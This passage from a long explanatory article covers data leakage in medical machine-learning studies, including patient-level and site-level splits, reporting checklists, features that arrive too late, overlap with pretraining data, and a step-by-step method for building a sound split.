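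A 2026 review of neuroimaging models, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, is more reassuring, rating 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. Almost all the studies explicitly described their training, validation and test sets. The ratings rely on what researchers wrote about their own splits, so they would miss a leak that the researchers hadn't noticed.

Dentistry looks much worse. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that detect or measure bone loss around the teeth on X-rays taken inside the mouth. The review searched seven databases up to June 2026 and included 16 publications, only four of which confirmed a patient-level split. A full set of these X-rays has 14 to 20 images of one patient, so a random split by image would usually put images of the same patient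 in both the training and test sets. Hashim and colleagues treat it as a red flag when a paper doesn't state the level at which it split the data.

| Survey | Field | Papers | Wrong split or leakage clear or not ruled out | Of these, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | Wearables and phones | 62 | 28 (45%) | 28 |
| *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* | Alzheimer's, MRI | 32 | 8 (25%) | 5 |
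| Young and colleagues | Alzheimer's, all data types | 44 | 17 (39%) | 6 rated high risk |
| *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* | Neuroimaging | 91 | 6 (7%) | not separated |
| Hashim and colleagues | Dental X-rays | 16 | 12 (75%) | not separated |

The Alzheimer's row for 32 papers counts only wrong splits and excludes the deliberate one, while the two rows below it also include other kinds of leakage. Much of the variation in the table comes from how the reviewers handled papers that didn't report how they split their data. Saeb and colleagues excluded papers that didn't explain their split, whereas the 12 dental papers were counted because they didn't confirm a split by patient. Some of those 12 teams probably did split by patient without reporting it.

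Most of the studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* also did not explicitly report splitting by patient. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* is a 2021 review of neural networks that diagnose cancer on scans. Half of its studies documented two data partitions or fewer, so their published scores may have come from the validation set or even the training set.

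The widest survey, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), covers fields beyond medicine. They found 20 papers from 17 fields that reported errors in their own field's machine-learning research. Together these papers identified 329 affected studies, and all 20 reported some form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound on the problem. It cannot be turned into a rate, because they started from papers that reported errors and did not count the sound studies in those fields. The 329 studies also include types of leakage other than patient-level leakage.

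### Why researchers keep doing it

Some teams cannot split by patient because the data they downloaded have no patient identifiers. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* used a public collection of 1,224 microscope images of biopsies from 230 patients, an average of 5.3 images each. The archive does not link the images to patients or slides, and the paper states that this made a patient-level split impossible. With that many images per patient, a random split would mean that nearly every test image came from a patient who also had images in the training set.

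BRISC2025, a newer public collection of brain MRI slices, has the same defect. According to *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, it comes split into 5,000 training and 1,000 test images, with no identifier for the patient, examination or scan. Users can remove near-identical slices but cannot tell whether other slices of the same brain remain in both sets. A developer who doesn't check may reasonably assume that the official split keeps each patient's slices in one set.

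The error also occurs in datasets that include identifiers. A widely used malaria collection from the US National Institutes of Health contains 27,558 images of single blood cells from about 200 patient slides. Every filename includes the slide's identifier, so grouping the cells by slide would be easy. Yet *MalariaNet* explains that the customary protocol is to split the cells at random. Each slide supplies about 138 cells on average, so practically every test cell comes from a slide that also has cells in the training set.

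Software makes this mistake easy. MATLAB's default and scikit-learn's basic splitting function both shuffle individual rows. To keep each patient's rows together in scikit-learn, a developer has to choose a different function and supply a column of patient numbers. Without patient numbers, neither program can detect that two rows come from the same person, so the code runs without a warning. The resulting score looks excellent, which gives the team little reason to look for a fault.

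Once a leaky score is in print, it also becomes the score to beat. A team that split the OASIS brain scans by patient would have had to explain why it scored so far below Hon and Khan, and could have avoided that by splitting by slice instead. Researchers may copy a leaky protocol in good faith, since a fair comparison normally requires using the same protocol as earlier papers. In the malaria case, a team that changed the protocol could no longer compare its score directly with those of earlier studies.

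Researchers have still cited studies that may have data leakage. The table in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* includes Google Scholar citation counts from January 2020. Studies with possible leakage had a median of 20 citations, compared with 12 for those with none detected. The papers came out at different times, so the medians aren't strictly comparable. The most cited study, with 107 citations, reported 99% accuracy, and Wen and colleagues could not tell whether it had split the data by person.

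### Two teams that corrected their own split

The best-known correction in medical imaging concerns CheXNet, a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on ChestX-ray14, the public dataset that Packhäuser and colleagues later used to re-identify patients, and reported that it outperformed the average of four radiologists on 420 test images.

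The first version of the preprint, posted in November 2017, described a random split with 80% for training and 20% for validation and did not mention patients. The collection has more than three X-rays per person on average, so a random split by image would have put many people in both sets. A revised version lists 28,744 patients for training, 1,672 for validation and 389 for testing, and states that no patient is in more than one set. These numbers add up to 30,805, the total number of people in the collection.

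Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared CheXNet with earlier models on all 14 diseases labelled in the collection, using a 70/10/20 split that again kept each patient in a single set. CheXNet had a higher AUC than the best earlier result on every disease, by more than 0.05 on four of them. In the revised version they still claim that CheXNet beat the radiologists, so the paper's main conclusions did not change after the correction. The original split may still have inflated the scores, because correcting a split can lower every score without changing the ranking.

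*MalariaNet*, which develops a malaria detector small enough to run on a microcontroller, also replaced the customary random split of cells, which it acknowledges using in its first version, with one that keeps all cells from a slide on the same side. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had measured how much slide leakage inflates results on this collection, or whether it changes which network looks best.

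Both teams could fix the problem in a new version of their own work. Dataset maintainers can do the same, as they did with version 3 of Kermany's retinal images, but a new version doesn't correct the papers that used the old one.

### What the reporting checklists ask for

Reporting checklists set out the details that researchers should include in a paper. Researchers have to follow one only if a journal requires it for publication, and even then it covers only how they report the experiment.

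*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It replaced a 2015 checklist written mainly for regression models. Item 12a asks researchers to describe how they used the data, "including whether the data were partitioned". A team could answer by reporting a random 70/15/15 split. The glossary gives a clearer rule, defining test data as data with "no overlap in participants between the training and evaluation data". Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist doesn't prescribe how to develop or test a model.

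Item 21 is useful for catching a leak because authors who follow it report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis. Most papers with a leak report only the number of images. If the hospital team with 1,000 photographs of 100 patients split them by photograph and filled in this item correctly, it would report nearly all 100 patients for training and about 80 each for validation and testing. These counts add up to about 260, which would show that some patients were in more than one set.

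In the 2024 update of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, Tejani and colleagues ask researchers to state the "level of data splitting (eg, patient- or image-level)" in the abstract. Item 20 covers the "Level at which partitions are disjoint", meaning the level at which the sets do not overlap. They also ask for the proportion of data in each set and a justification for it (item 19), so reporting only "70/15/15" would not be enough.

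Even so, CLAIM doesn't require a patient-level split. A team that writes "image level" under item 20 has given the information requested. That is still progress, but it only helps readers who know about the problem and can discount the score.

Item 19 of CLAIM recommends using established splits of openly available data so that results are easier to compare with earlier papers. This is sensible if the split keeps each patient's data in one set, but otherwise it may preserve an old leak. That could happen with version 2 of Kermany's retinal images, or with a collection such as BRISC2025, whose official split is by image.

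STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a checklist for studies of how accurately an AI test diagnoses a disease. Like TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, it is a guide to what researchers should report.

### Judging a study instead of describing it

People who review prediction models use *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces a 2019 version, to judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. It defines data leakage as the accidental inclusion of development data in the testing phase. Its glossary adds that test data should ideally differ from the data used for training, tuning and model selection, "such that participants do not overlap between the training and evaluation data".

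This wording names the person as the unit, although "ideally" softens it. The tool still has more force than a reporting checklist because reviewers can use it to mark a study down for its design. They usually do this after publication, during a systematic review.

*Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, applied PROBAST+AI and specifically considered whether the same patients were in both the development and test data. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review about a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the 2019 version of the tool instead of a full PROBAST+AI assessment. Many of the studies it covered predated the new tool and didn't report safeguards against leakage, so the reviewers expected a full assessment to mostly measure poor reporting rather than demonstrated bias.

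### Do researchers comply?

There is little evidence on compliance, and most of it is indirect. The dental review is the most informative, because its searches ran until June 2026, more than six years after the first version of CLAIM, and three quarters of the papers did not confirm that they had split their data by patient. Some of those papers predate CLAIM, though, since the earliest is from 2018. Tejani and colleagues write that others who scored papers against the original checklist found variable adherence, but note that they did not design the checklist as a scoring system.

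The 2021 review of cancer-imaging studies found that documentation had improved over time and that compliance was highest in high-impact clinical journals. The reviewers take this as evidence that checking design and reporting during peer review is valuable. Prominent journals may also attract more careful teams, in which case requiring the checklist at other journals would help less.

Researchers have only just begun to measure adherence to TRIPOD+AI. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduced a scoring system meant to allow comparison of reporting completeness across fields. A high score would not show that a study's split was sound, since a team can fully report a record-level split.

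### What regulators expect

Medical device companies face stricter review than academic researchers do, but the rules on data splitting are mostly recommendations. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends that companies explain how they kept their test data independent of their development data. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but the agency decides whether many devices can be sold, so a company that can't show its test data were independent risks a delay or a refusal.

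The European Union's AI Act is law, but its definition of testing data doesn't mention patients, so it leaves open whether two scans of one person count as independent. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices had not taken effect by December 2026.

International principles of good machine learning practice give the most specific guidance on sources of dependence between training and test data. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten such principles in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. Under one of the 2021 principles, training and test sets should be appropriately independent, and developers should consider and address possible sources of dependence, including the patient, the way the data were acquired and the site. The principles are voluntary, but following them requires more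 than splitting the data by patient.

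## When is splitting by patient the wrong choice, or not enough?

In general, the data should be split so that the test imitates the intended use. Splitting by patient suits a model that will diagnose new patients at the hospitals that supplied its data. It is the wrong choice for a model that will follow patients whose earlier records it already has, and it is too easy a test for one that will be used at a different hospital.

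| What the program will do | What will be new to it | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose people on their first visit to the same hospital | The person | By patient |
| Forecast the course of patients with earlier records | The period | By time |
| Diagnose people at a hospital that supplied no data | The hospital and the person | By site |

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher who reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper, put this rule into mathematical form in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a 2017 article in which the paper's reviewers and authors argue about it. In simplified form, write $z$ for the person a record comes from and $f$ for the model. For diagnosis, the developer wants the error averaged over everyone who might come in:

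$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid z}\big[\text{error of } f(x)\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over one person's records, and the outer average is over people. To estimate the whole expression, the developer has to keep the people in the test set out of the training set. For a forecast about a known patient, only the inner average matters, with $z$ fixed. That patient's earlier records then belong in the training set, because the finished program will have them too.

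### Known patients and the order of events

A patient-level test can badly underrate a program built for patients whose data it was trained on. In Saeb and colleagues' smartphone data, a random forest trained on one volunteer misclassified 27% of another volunteer's movements. An app that first records its owner walking and climbing stairs should do much better. The record-level split is closer to this use, but its 2% error is probably too low, because shuffling put windows recorded seconds apart into both the training and test sets.

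*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem in brain recordings. Trials recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrode contact and the person's background brain state. The paper therefore recommends splitting by whole blocks or sessions for tests within one person.

Data splits for forecasting also have to follow time order. If the hospital team wants to predict whether a known patient's retinopathy will worsen within a year, a random record-level split might put the patient's 2025 visit in the training set and the 2022 visit in the test set. The model could then predict the patient's condition in 2023 partly from what the doctor found in 2025. In their part of the 2017 article, Saeb and colleagues write that even where a patient's own data belong in the training set, a random record-level split is wrong because it ignores time.

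The team could instead train on visits up to the end of 2023 and test on visits from 2025. It has to leave out visits from 2024, because nobody knows until December 2024 whether a patient seen in December 2023 got worse within a year.

### The 2017 dispute

Max Little, a mathematician and the paper's other reviewer, objected to patient-level splits even for diagnosis, mainly on statistical grounds. Suppose each record in a dataset comes from picking a person at random from a pool, then drawing one record from that person's own distribution. One person's records will resemble each other, so a flexible model can confuse identity with disease. But every record is still an independent draw from the same mixture of people, and a random record-level split keeps it that way. Splitting by patient puts different people, and so different distributions, in the training and test sets. Little concludes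 that the patient-level score is then not a consistent estimate of the error on new data.

Saeb and colleagues reply by asking what the program is for. They write that on a reasonably small dataset, a record-level test would make it possible to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. Any feature that identifies a person would work in such a test, but it would not help diagnose a new patient.

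Little's argument is valid, but it guarantees an estimate only for the next draw from the same pool. If the pool is the hospital team's 100 patients, the next draw is another photograph of one of them. If the pool is everyone the hospital might ever treat, say a million people, then 1,000 independent draws would probably all come from different people, and would certainly not include ten photographs of each of 100 people. A dataset like that comes from choosing people first and then collecting several records from each, which is the model Saeb and colleagues had in mind.

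Little also offered evidence that one person's records are independent of each other. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the average correlation between a person's successive recordings was only 0.06. But a correlation computed within one person measures variation around that person's own average, so it can't detect a feature that stays the same in all of the person's recordings. In Saeb and colleagues' simulation, with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, successive records of one person are uncorrelated by design. Across people with the same diagnosis, however, two records of the same person have a correlation of $b^2/(b^2+c^2)$, or 0.8, which causes leakage when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

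In the same voice data, Little found that for one feature, every left-out person's distribution differed significantly from that of the people in the training set. He regards this as a flaw in the test, but the test is realistic for a program that will diagnose new patients, because their voices will also differ from the training voices.

Little also objects that leaving people out makes models underfit. If one person's records hold an essential part of the pattern, no model can learn that part without them. He therefore thinks the patient-level score may be too low, which would be another explanation for the gap that Saeb and colleagues found. This is reasonable up to a point, since a patient-level score from 30 people is a poor guide to how a model trained on 3,000 would perform. But the model will also do badly on a new patient whose pattern is missing from the training set, so the score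 is still about right for the model as it stands.

Later experiments are also evidence against underfitting as the main explanation. Yagis and colleagues' networks scored 95% on brain slices with shuffled diagnoses, where there was no real link between image and diagnosis to underfit. Rumala's networks scored 97% when cross-validation split the data by scan and 39% on new people.

Little's argument is stronger when he says that the real problem is the confound, which changing the split does not remove. Varoquaux agrees that a different split can measure the effect of a confound but cannot fix it. Little's example is a dataset in which all the healthy people are younger than the patients. If every patient were over 70 and every healthy person under 60, a program that only estimated age would get a perfect score on any patient-level split. In a memory clinic where everyone is over 70, it would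 classify everyone as ill. Little adds that the patient-level split could make matters worse, because readers would trust a result that followed the rule.

Varoquaux describes one way to test for such a confound. Researchers had built a model that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement blurs the image systematically, so the model might have been detecting movement instead of age. The researchers also tested it on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Such a subset leaves out many people, and movement could easily cause errors in a model trained only on it.

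Identity is harder to control by matching. A developer can match patients and healthy people by age, but not by individual anatomy, such as the shape of their ribs. Little advises running both kinds of split and, if the scores differ unexpectedly, looking for an identity confound and fixing it. If the developer cannot remove the confound, the patient-level score is the one that applies to a new patient.

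Varoquaux accepts patient-level testing for diagnosis, but warns against leaving out one person at a time. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* still calls that method standard for testing on new people, and Varoquaux says it is the norm in medical imaging. A test set of one person gives a poor measure of the error, even over many folds. In a diagnostic study, each person usually has one diagnosis, so an AUC can't be calculated from a single fold. Researchers then pool the predictions of many different models, which Varoquaux considers illegitimate because each test person also helped to train the models for the other folds. He recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data and many repeated splits, which also avoids relying on a single random hold-out set. This criticism does not justify dividing a patient's records between the training and test sets.

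Saeb and colleagues concede that a patient-level split can still give overly optimistic results. In a small dataset, the developer has seen every patient, even if the algorithm has not, and may adjust the settings until the algorithm predicts those patients correctly. They call this reuse of the test data the most important problem with patient-level cross-validation. They recommend either a large dataset with the test patients set aside from the start or a preregistered replication study. They still see almost no case for record-level splits in diagnosis.

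### What changes at a new hospital

Hospitals differ in their machines, their patients and the way their doctors label disease. A patient-level split within one hospital doesn't test how a model handles these differences. Mixing several hospitals and then splitting by patient doesn't help much either, because every hospital in the test set is also in the training set.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how much this matters. They combined 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of model to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal sinus rhythm. Each source took a turn as the "new hospital". The researchers used the other four sources to train a model, and estimated its performance in two ways:

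1. In ordinary four-fold cross-validation, they mixed the four sources and divided the recordings at random.
2. In leave-source-out cross-validation, each fold was one whole source, so they trained on three sources and scored the model on the fourth.

They then trained the final model on all four sources, tested it on the fifth, and compared the result with both estimates. The table shows the errors in AUC, averaged over the diagnoses. A positive average error means the estimate was too optimistic. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines the average error with the spread around it.

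| Model | Average error, ordinary | Average error, leave-source-out | Typical error, ordinary | Typical error, leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for all four models, while leave-source-out cross-validation was about right on average for three and slightly pessimistic for the transformer. But the leave-source-out estimates varied more than the ordinary ones for every model except XGBoost, so the typical error improved only a little for the two neural networks. With only five sources, the average errors are also uncertain. The ResNet's, −0.006, could easily be off by 0.06.

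Some of the optimism may come from ordinary patient-level leakage. Four of the sources had no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not keep each person's recordings in the same split. At least one of these, the European source, had more recordings than patients. Leakage probably explains only a small part of the error, since the largest source had one recording per person.

Leinonen and colleagues trained a ResNet to identify a recording's source from the heart signal, age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, while always naming the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time. Knowing the source helps with diagnosis because some diagnoses are much more common in one source than another. About 38% of the recordings from the largest Chinese source are labelled sinus bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, compared with 3% of those from the European source. A model that recognises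 the source can adjust its predictions accordingly, which raises its score on a random split but doesn't help at a hospital outside the dataset. The study doesn't show that its diagnostic models did this. The same thing can happen when researchers merge public datasets, as with the brain-tumour images. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* found that accuracy on those images also depended strongly on the source.

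In pathology, information can leak through shared institutions even when the split by patient is perfect. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, checked WSI-VQA, a set of questions and answers about microscope slides. No patient was in both the training and test sets, but every test patient came from an institution that had also supplied training patients. Each laboratory has its own stains and scanners. Using features from two widely used pathology encoders, a simple classifier could identify a slide's institution with AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980.

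The remedy is to keep each institution's data in a single split, as Leinonen and colleagues did. If there are few institutions, the performance estimate may be too low, because each one left out takes much of the variety from the training set. With data from three hospitals, leaving one out removes about a third. Splitting by institution is unnecessary if only the hospitals that supply the data will use the model. Leinonen and colleagues consider ordinary cross-validation suitable in that case.

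After leave-source-out cross-validation, the finished model still needs external validation. Testing it on later data from the same hospital is a weaker check than testing it at another hospital, because most of a hospital's practices stay the same over time.

Testing at one external hospital isn't enough to show how well a model will perform elsewhere. In another experiment, Leinonen and colleagues trained on a single source, cross-validated within it and then tested on each of the other four. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and training source, the cross-validated AUC was higher than the average AUC on the other sources. Yet models trained on any of the other sources did best on recordings from Shandong Provincial Hospital, and some models scored higher on a new source than in their own cross-validation. Almost 60% of the Shandong recordings were normal, which may have made them easier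 to classify. A developer who tested externally only at Shandong could have concluded that the model performs as well at new hospitals as in cross-validation.

### Features that arrive too late

A model can also fail in use because its inputs don't exist yet when the doctor needs the prediction. Hospital billing codes are a well-documented example. Staff record diagnoses as International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes and finalise them only after the patient has left or died.

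Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well diagnostic codes alone predict death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 people from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. Their split was stricter than an ordinary patient-level one. They divided the admissions by date into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, then removed from the later sets anyone who also had an admission in the training set. Even so, three standard models reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that also used many other parts of the record.

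The most important codes show why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. A prediction that relies on a diagnosis of brain death comes too late to serve as a warning. One of the more important codes for XGBoost was a superficial injury to the cornea, which was apparently a sign of survival. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems only when a patient is stable.

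They then looked at 92 frequently cited studies that had used MIMIC data to predict something during the same admission. Of these, 37 (40%) had included ICD codes among the inputs, although staff derive the codes after discharge, according to the database's documentation. The experiment shows that the codes are enough to produce a near-perfect score without any useful foresight, but not how much any of the 37 results were inflated. Those models had other inputs, and some codes, such as diabetes, describe things doctors knew from the first day.

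No method of assigning patients to sets can remove this leak, because it comes from the features. The codes arrive just as late for test patients as for training patients, so the model does equally well on both. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only what the record system had stored by then. The hospital's "present on admission" flags don't solve the problem, because staff add them after assigning the codes.

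A similar leak appears to inflate the accuracy of models that screen for heart disease using health surveys. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that ten kinds of model all reached an AUC of about 0.89. Removing two features that people have only after a diagnosis lowered the AUC by 0.049 to 0.051 in every model. The near-identical losses suggest that the extra accuracy came from those two features rather than from the type of model.

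Researchers can make the same mistake when they test language models on complete patient histories. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to identify sepsis. If the test case mentions that doctors have started antibiotics, the model can infer the diagnosis from the treatment.

### Test patients in the pretraining data

Many medical AI developers now start from a foundation model that another team pretrained on a very large dataset, and adapt it to their own task with data from a few hundred or thousand patients. Even if they split those patients correctly, test data can still leak, because some of the test patients may have been in the pretraining dataset.

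The effect of overlap between the pretraining data and the test patients depends largely on whether the pretraining included diagnoses. Most foundation models learn from unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Such a model may represent the test patients' images unusually well, but it hasn't been shown their diagnoses. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a 2026 review, says that this overlap isn't necessarily leakage, strictly speaking, although it makes the test less independent. If the pretraining included labels, the overlap has the same effect as a record-level split.

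Both situations occur in EEG research. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) compares its model with earlier ones and audits what each was pretrained on. One earlier model, BIOT, had been pretrained on labelled data from 20 of the 24 case folders in the CHB-MIT test collection, and those folders supplied 87.1% of the positive test cases. Another, LaBraM, had probably been pretrained on recordings, without labels, of all ten test subjects in a different task. *NeurDuo-EEG* keeps both models in its comparison and marks the affected results, partly because no version of LaBraM without the overlap exists. *NOMAD-EEG* (2026) found that three of the models it tested had been trained on the large hospital archive that also supplies four of the standard test sets. It treats those models' results on those test sets as evidence of performance on familiar data, not on external data.

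Brain scans have smaller overlaps. *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (2026) compared file names and found that 37 of the 235 scans (15.7%) in its test of mild cognitive impairment were also in the pretraining collection, as were 8.7% of those in its test of age prediction. Matching file names misses other scans of the same people, so the share of patients who appear in both could be higher.

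The largest overlaps are in pathology, where Zhang, Kang and colleagues audited models that answer questions about microscope slides. They looked at instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on questions and answers about particular slides, so the training data include something close to labels. Most instruction-tuning collections draw on the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). One widely used training collection, WSI-Bench, contained 92.3% of the patients in one popular test, 100% of those in another, and 83.1% of those in its own test set.

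Zhang, Kang and colleagues then tested one published model on both new patients and patients from its training data. In four comparisons, the model scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on those from its training data. This direction is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The largest comparison had 325 items on training patients and 58 on new ones, and its gap of 3.8 points has a standard error of about 7. The four comparisons also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

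Two other studies found no clear effect. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (Zoellin, Merk and György, 2026) compared 34 pretrained encoders on 39 tasks with eye images, using a 70/15/15 split by participant wherever the data had identifiers. Leaving out the datasets known to be in at least one encoder's pretraining data did not change the main findings, and the encoder with the highest risk of leakage was still among the best. The best encoder overall had been pretrained only on pathology slides. Because the comparison uses rankings, it could miss an effect that raised most encoders' scores by a similar amount.

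Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for close matches to test images. Xu checked by hand the 20 images that the search flagged most strongly, and nearly all the matches were the same type of scan from the same angle, but of a different patient. Any effect on the models' answers was too small to detect. This is reassuring about one open collection of figures, but it can't rule out overlap with test images for models whose developers keep their data secret. Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues (2026), in *UltraBench 2*, found that outsiders can't determine the overlap for some ultrasound models.

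Developers who do their own pretraining can avoid the problem by setting the test patients aside before it starts. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) reserved 496 people from the ADNI collection and kept two other collections out of pretraining. It also reserved a quarter of the eligible people in another collection, then split that quarter 70/15/15 by person. A team that downloads a pretrained model can't do this, so it needs test patients whose data the model's developers could not have had. PathBench, a pathology benchmark described in the 2026 review *Pathology Foundation Models*, uses private data from ten hospitals for this reason.

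## How is a sound split made and checked?

If a program will diagnose new patients, the team should put all of each patient's records in the same set (training, validation or test) before fitting anything to the data. The code is short, and most of the work is identifying which records belong to the same person.

1. Link the records. Give every record a patient number, and merge the numbers if one person has several. Both eyes, repeat visits and near-identical copies of an image all belong to one patient.
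2. Make the patient the unit. Build a table with one row per patient, showing the diagnosis and the number of records.
3. Stratify. Group the patients by diagnosis and, if some have far more records than others, by number of records too.
4. Assign. Shuffle each group with a fixed seed and deal its patients out 70/15/15.
5. Save the three lists of patient numbers and the seed, and confirm that no number is in two lists.
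6. Only now normalise, fill in missing values, select features, oversample and augment. Fit each step on the training records alone, then apply the fitted normalisation, filling-in and feature selection unchanged to the other two sets.

```
records.patient = link(records)
patients = one row per patient: diagnosis, n_records

for each group of patients with the same diagnosis and similar n_records:
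    shuffle(group, seed)
    deal group into train, val, test in the ratio 70 : 15 : 15

save(train, val, test, seed)
stop if any patient is in two lists

prep  = fit scaling, imputation and feature selection on train records
model = fit on augment(oversample(prep(train records)))
tune the model's settings on prep(val records)
score the finished model once on prep(test records)
```

Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, suggest that splitting by record might suit diagnosis at a single hospital visit. That would be reasonable only if most of the program's patients had earlier visits in its training data.

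The saved lists matter more than the seed, because the same seed gives a different split if someone adds a patient or sorts the table differently, and former test patients can then end up in the training set. The seed is still worth fixing before anyone sees a score. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public data tables. Picking the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, although the effect disappeared once tables reached about 5,000 rows.

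### What goes wrong if the last steps come first

Some preparation is safe before the split. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) allows any fixed conversion that estimates nothing from the data, such as a change of units. The operations in step 6 are not safe before the split because each one uses some records to alter others.

Fitting normalisation on all the data does the least harm. Normalisation usually subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so computing these from all 1,000 photographs lets the test photographs slightly influence the training data. In Roth's experiments, fitting such steps on all rows never inflated the AUC by more than 0.005. The likely reason, given in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection*, is that normalisation and filling in missing values don't use the diagnosis. Roth's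 tables mostly had independent rows, and Roth leaves open whether the result holds for images or grouped records. Fitting the normalisation on only the training set takes no extra effort, so there is no reason to rely on the error being small.

Selecting features before the split can be much worse. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* demonstrates this with 200 records, 10,000 random features and random labels, so the features cannot predict the labels. Choosing the 25 best features from all 200 records and then splitting gives a test accuracy of 76%, while choosing them from the training records alone gives 50%. Some of the 10,000 features will match the labels by luck in both the training and test records, and selecting on all the records picks out those features.

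Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found the same effect in brain scans. They predicted three traits from maps of the connections between brain regions and measured success by the correlation between predicted and true values. When they selected features using only the training data, the correlation for attention problems was 0.01, which is useless for prediction. Selecting features using all participants, including those in the test set, raised it to 0.48. For age, which the scans predict well, the correlation rose only from 0.80 to 0.83.

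Roth found that selecting features before the split had almost no effect on typical tables (median 18 features), but raised AUC by an average of 0.018 on tables with many features per row. The risk is therefore greatest in studies with thousands of measurements on a few hundred patients. Other steps that use the labels are also risky, such as target encoding, which replaces a category (a postcode, for example) with its average outcome. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), target encoding before the split raised the AUC by 0.098 on one dataset and by practically nothing on another, where the AUC without leakage was already close to 1.

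Leakage can lower the score as well as raise it. When Rosenblatt and colleagues removed the influence of variables such as age and sex using data from all participants, the correlations fell by up to 0.09.

Oversampling adds records of the rarer class so that a model doesn't favour the common one. The popular SMOTE method invents each new record at a point between a real record and one of its near neighbours. If the team runs it before splitting, some invented training records will lie very close to a real test record with the same label. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) compared both orders on 15 datasets of measurements from medical scans. Oversampling first inflated the AUC by up to 0.34. When the outcomes were random, it produced AUCs of up to 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for oversampling after the split. Undersampling,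 which discards records of the common class, inflated the AUC by at most 0.042 when done first.

Demircioğlu checked 34 scan-measurement papers from 2023 and found that five had probably made this error. Demircioğlu also estimates that one published AUC of 0.85, for finding bone metastases that radiologists cannot see, should have been about 0.65 to 0.70. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the bias grows in proportion to the class imbalance. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) trace the same mistake in a group of studies that reported near-perfect results when predicting premature birth from recordings of the womb's electrical activity.

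Splitting by patient afterwards can't repair this, because an invented record that lies between two patients belongs to neither. Augmentation makes flipped or rotated copies of real images. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that if developers augment before splitting, the test set may consist mostly of variants of training images. A patient-level split keeps the variants together if every copy keeps its patient number, but the test set then contains altered images, so the team should still augment only the training set.

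### The 1,000 photographs again

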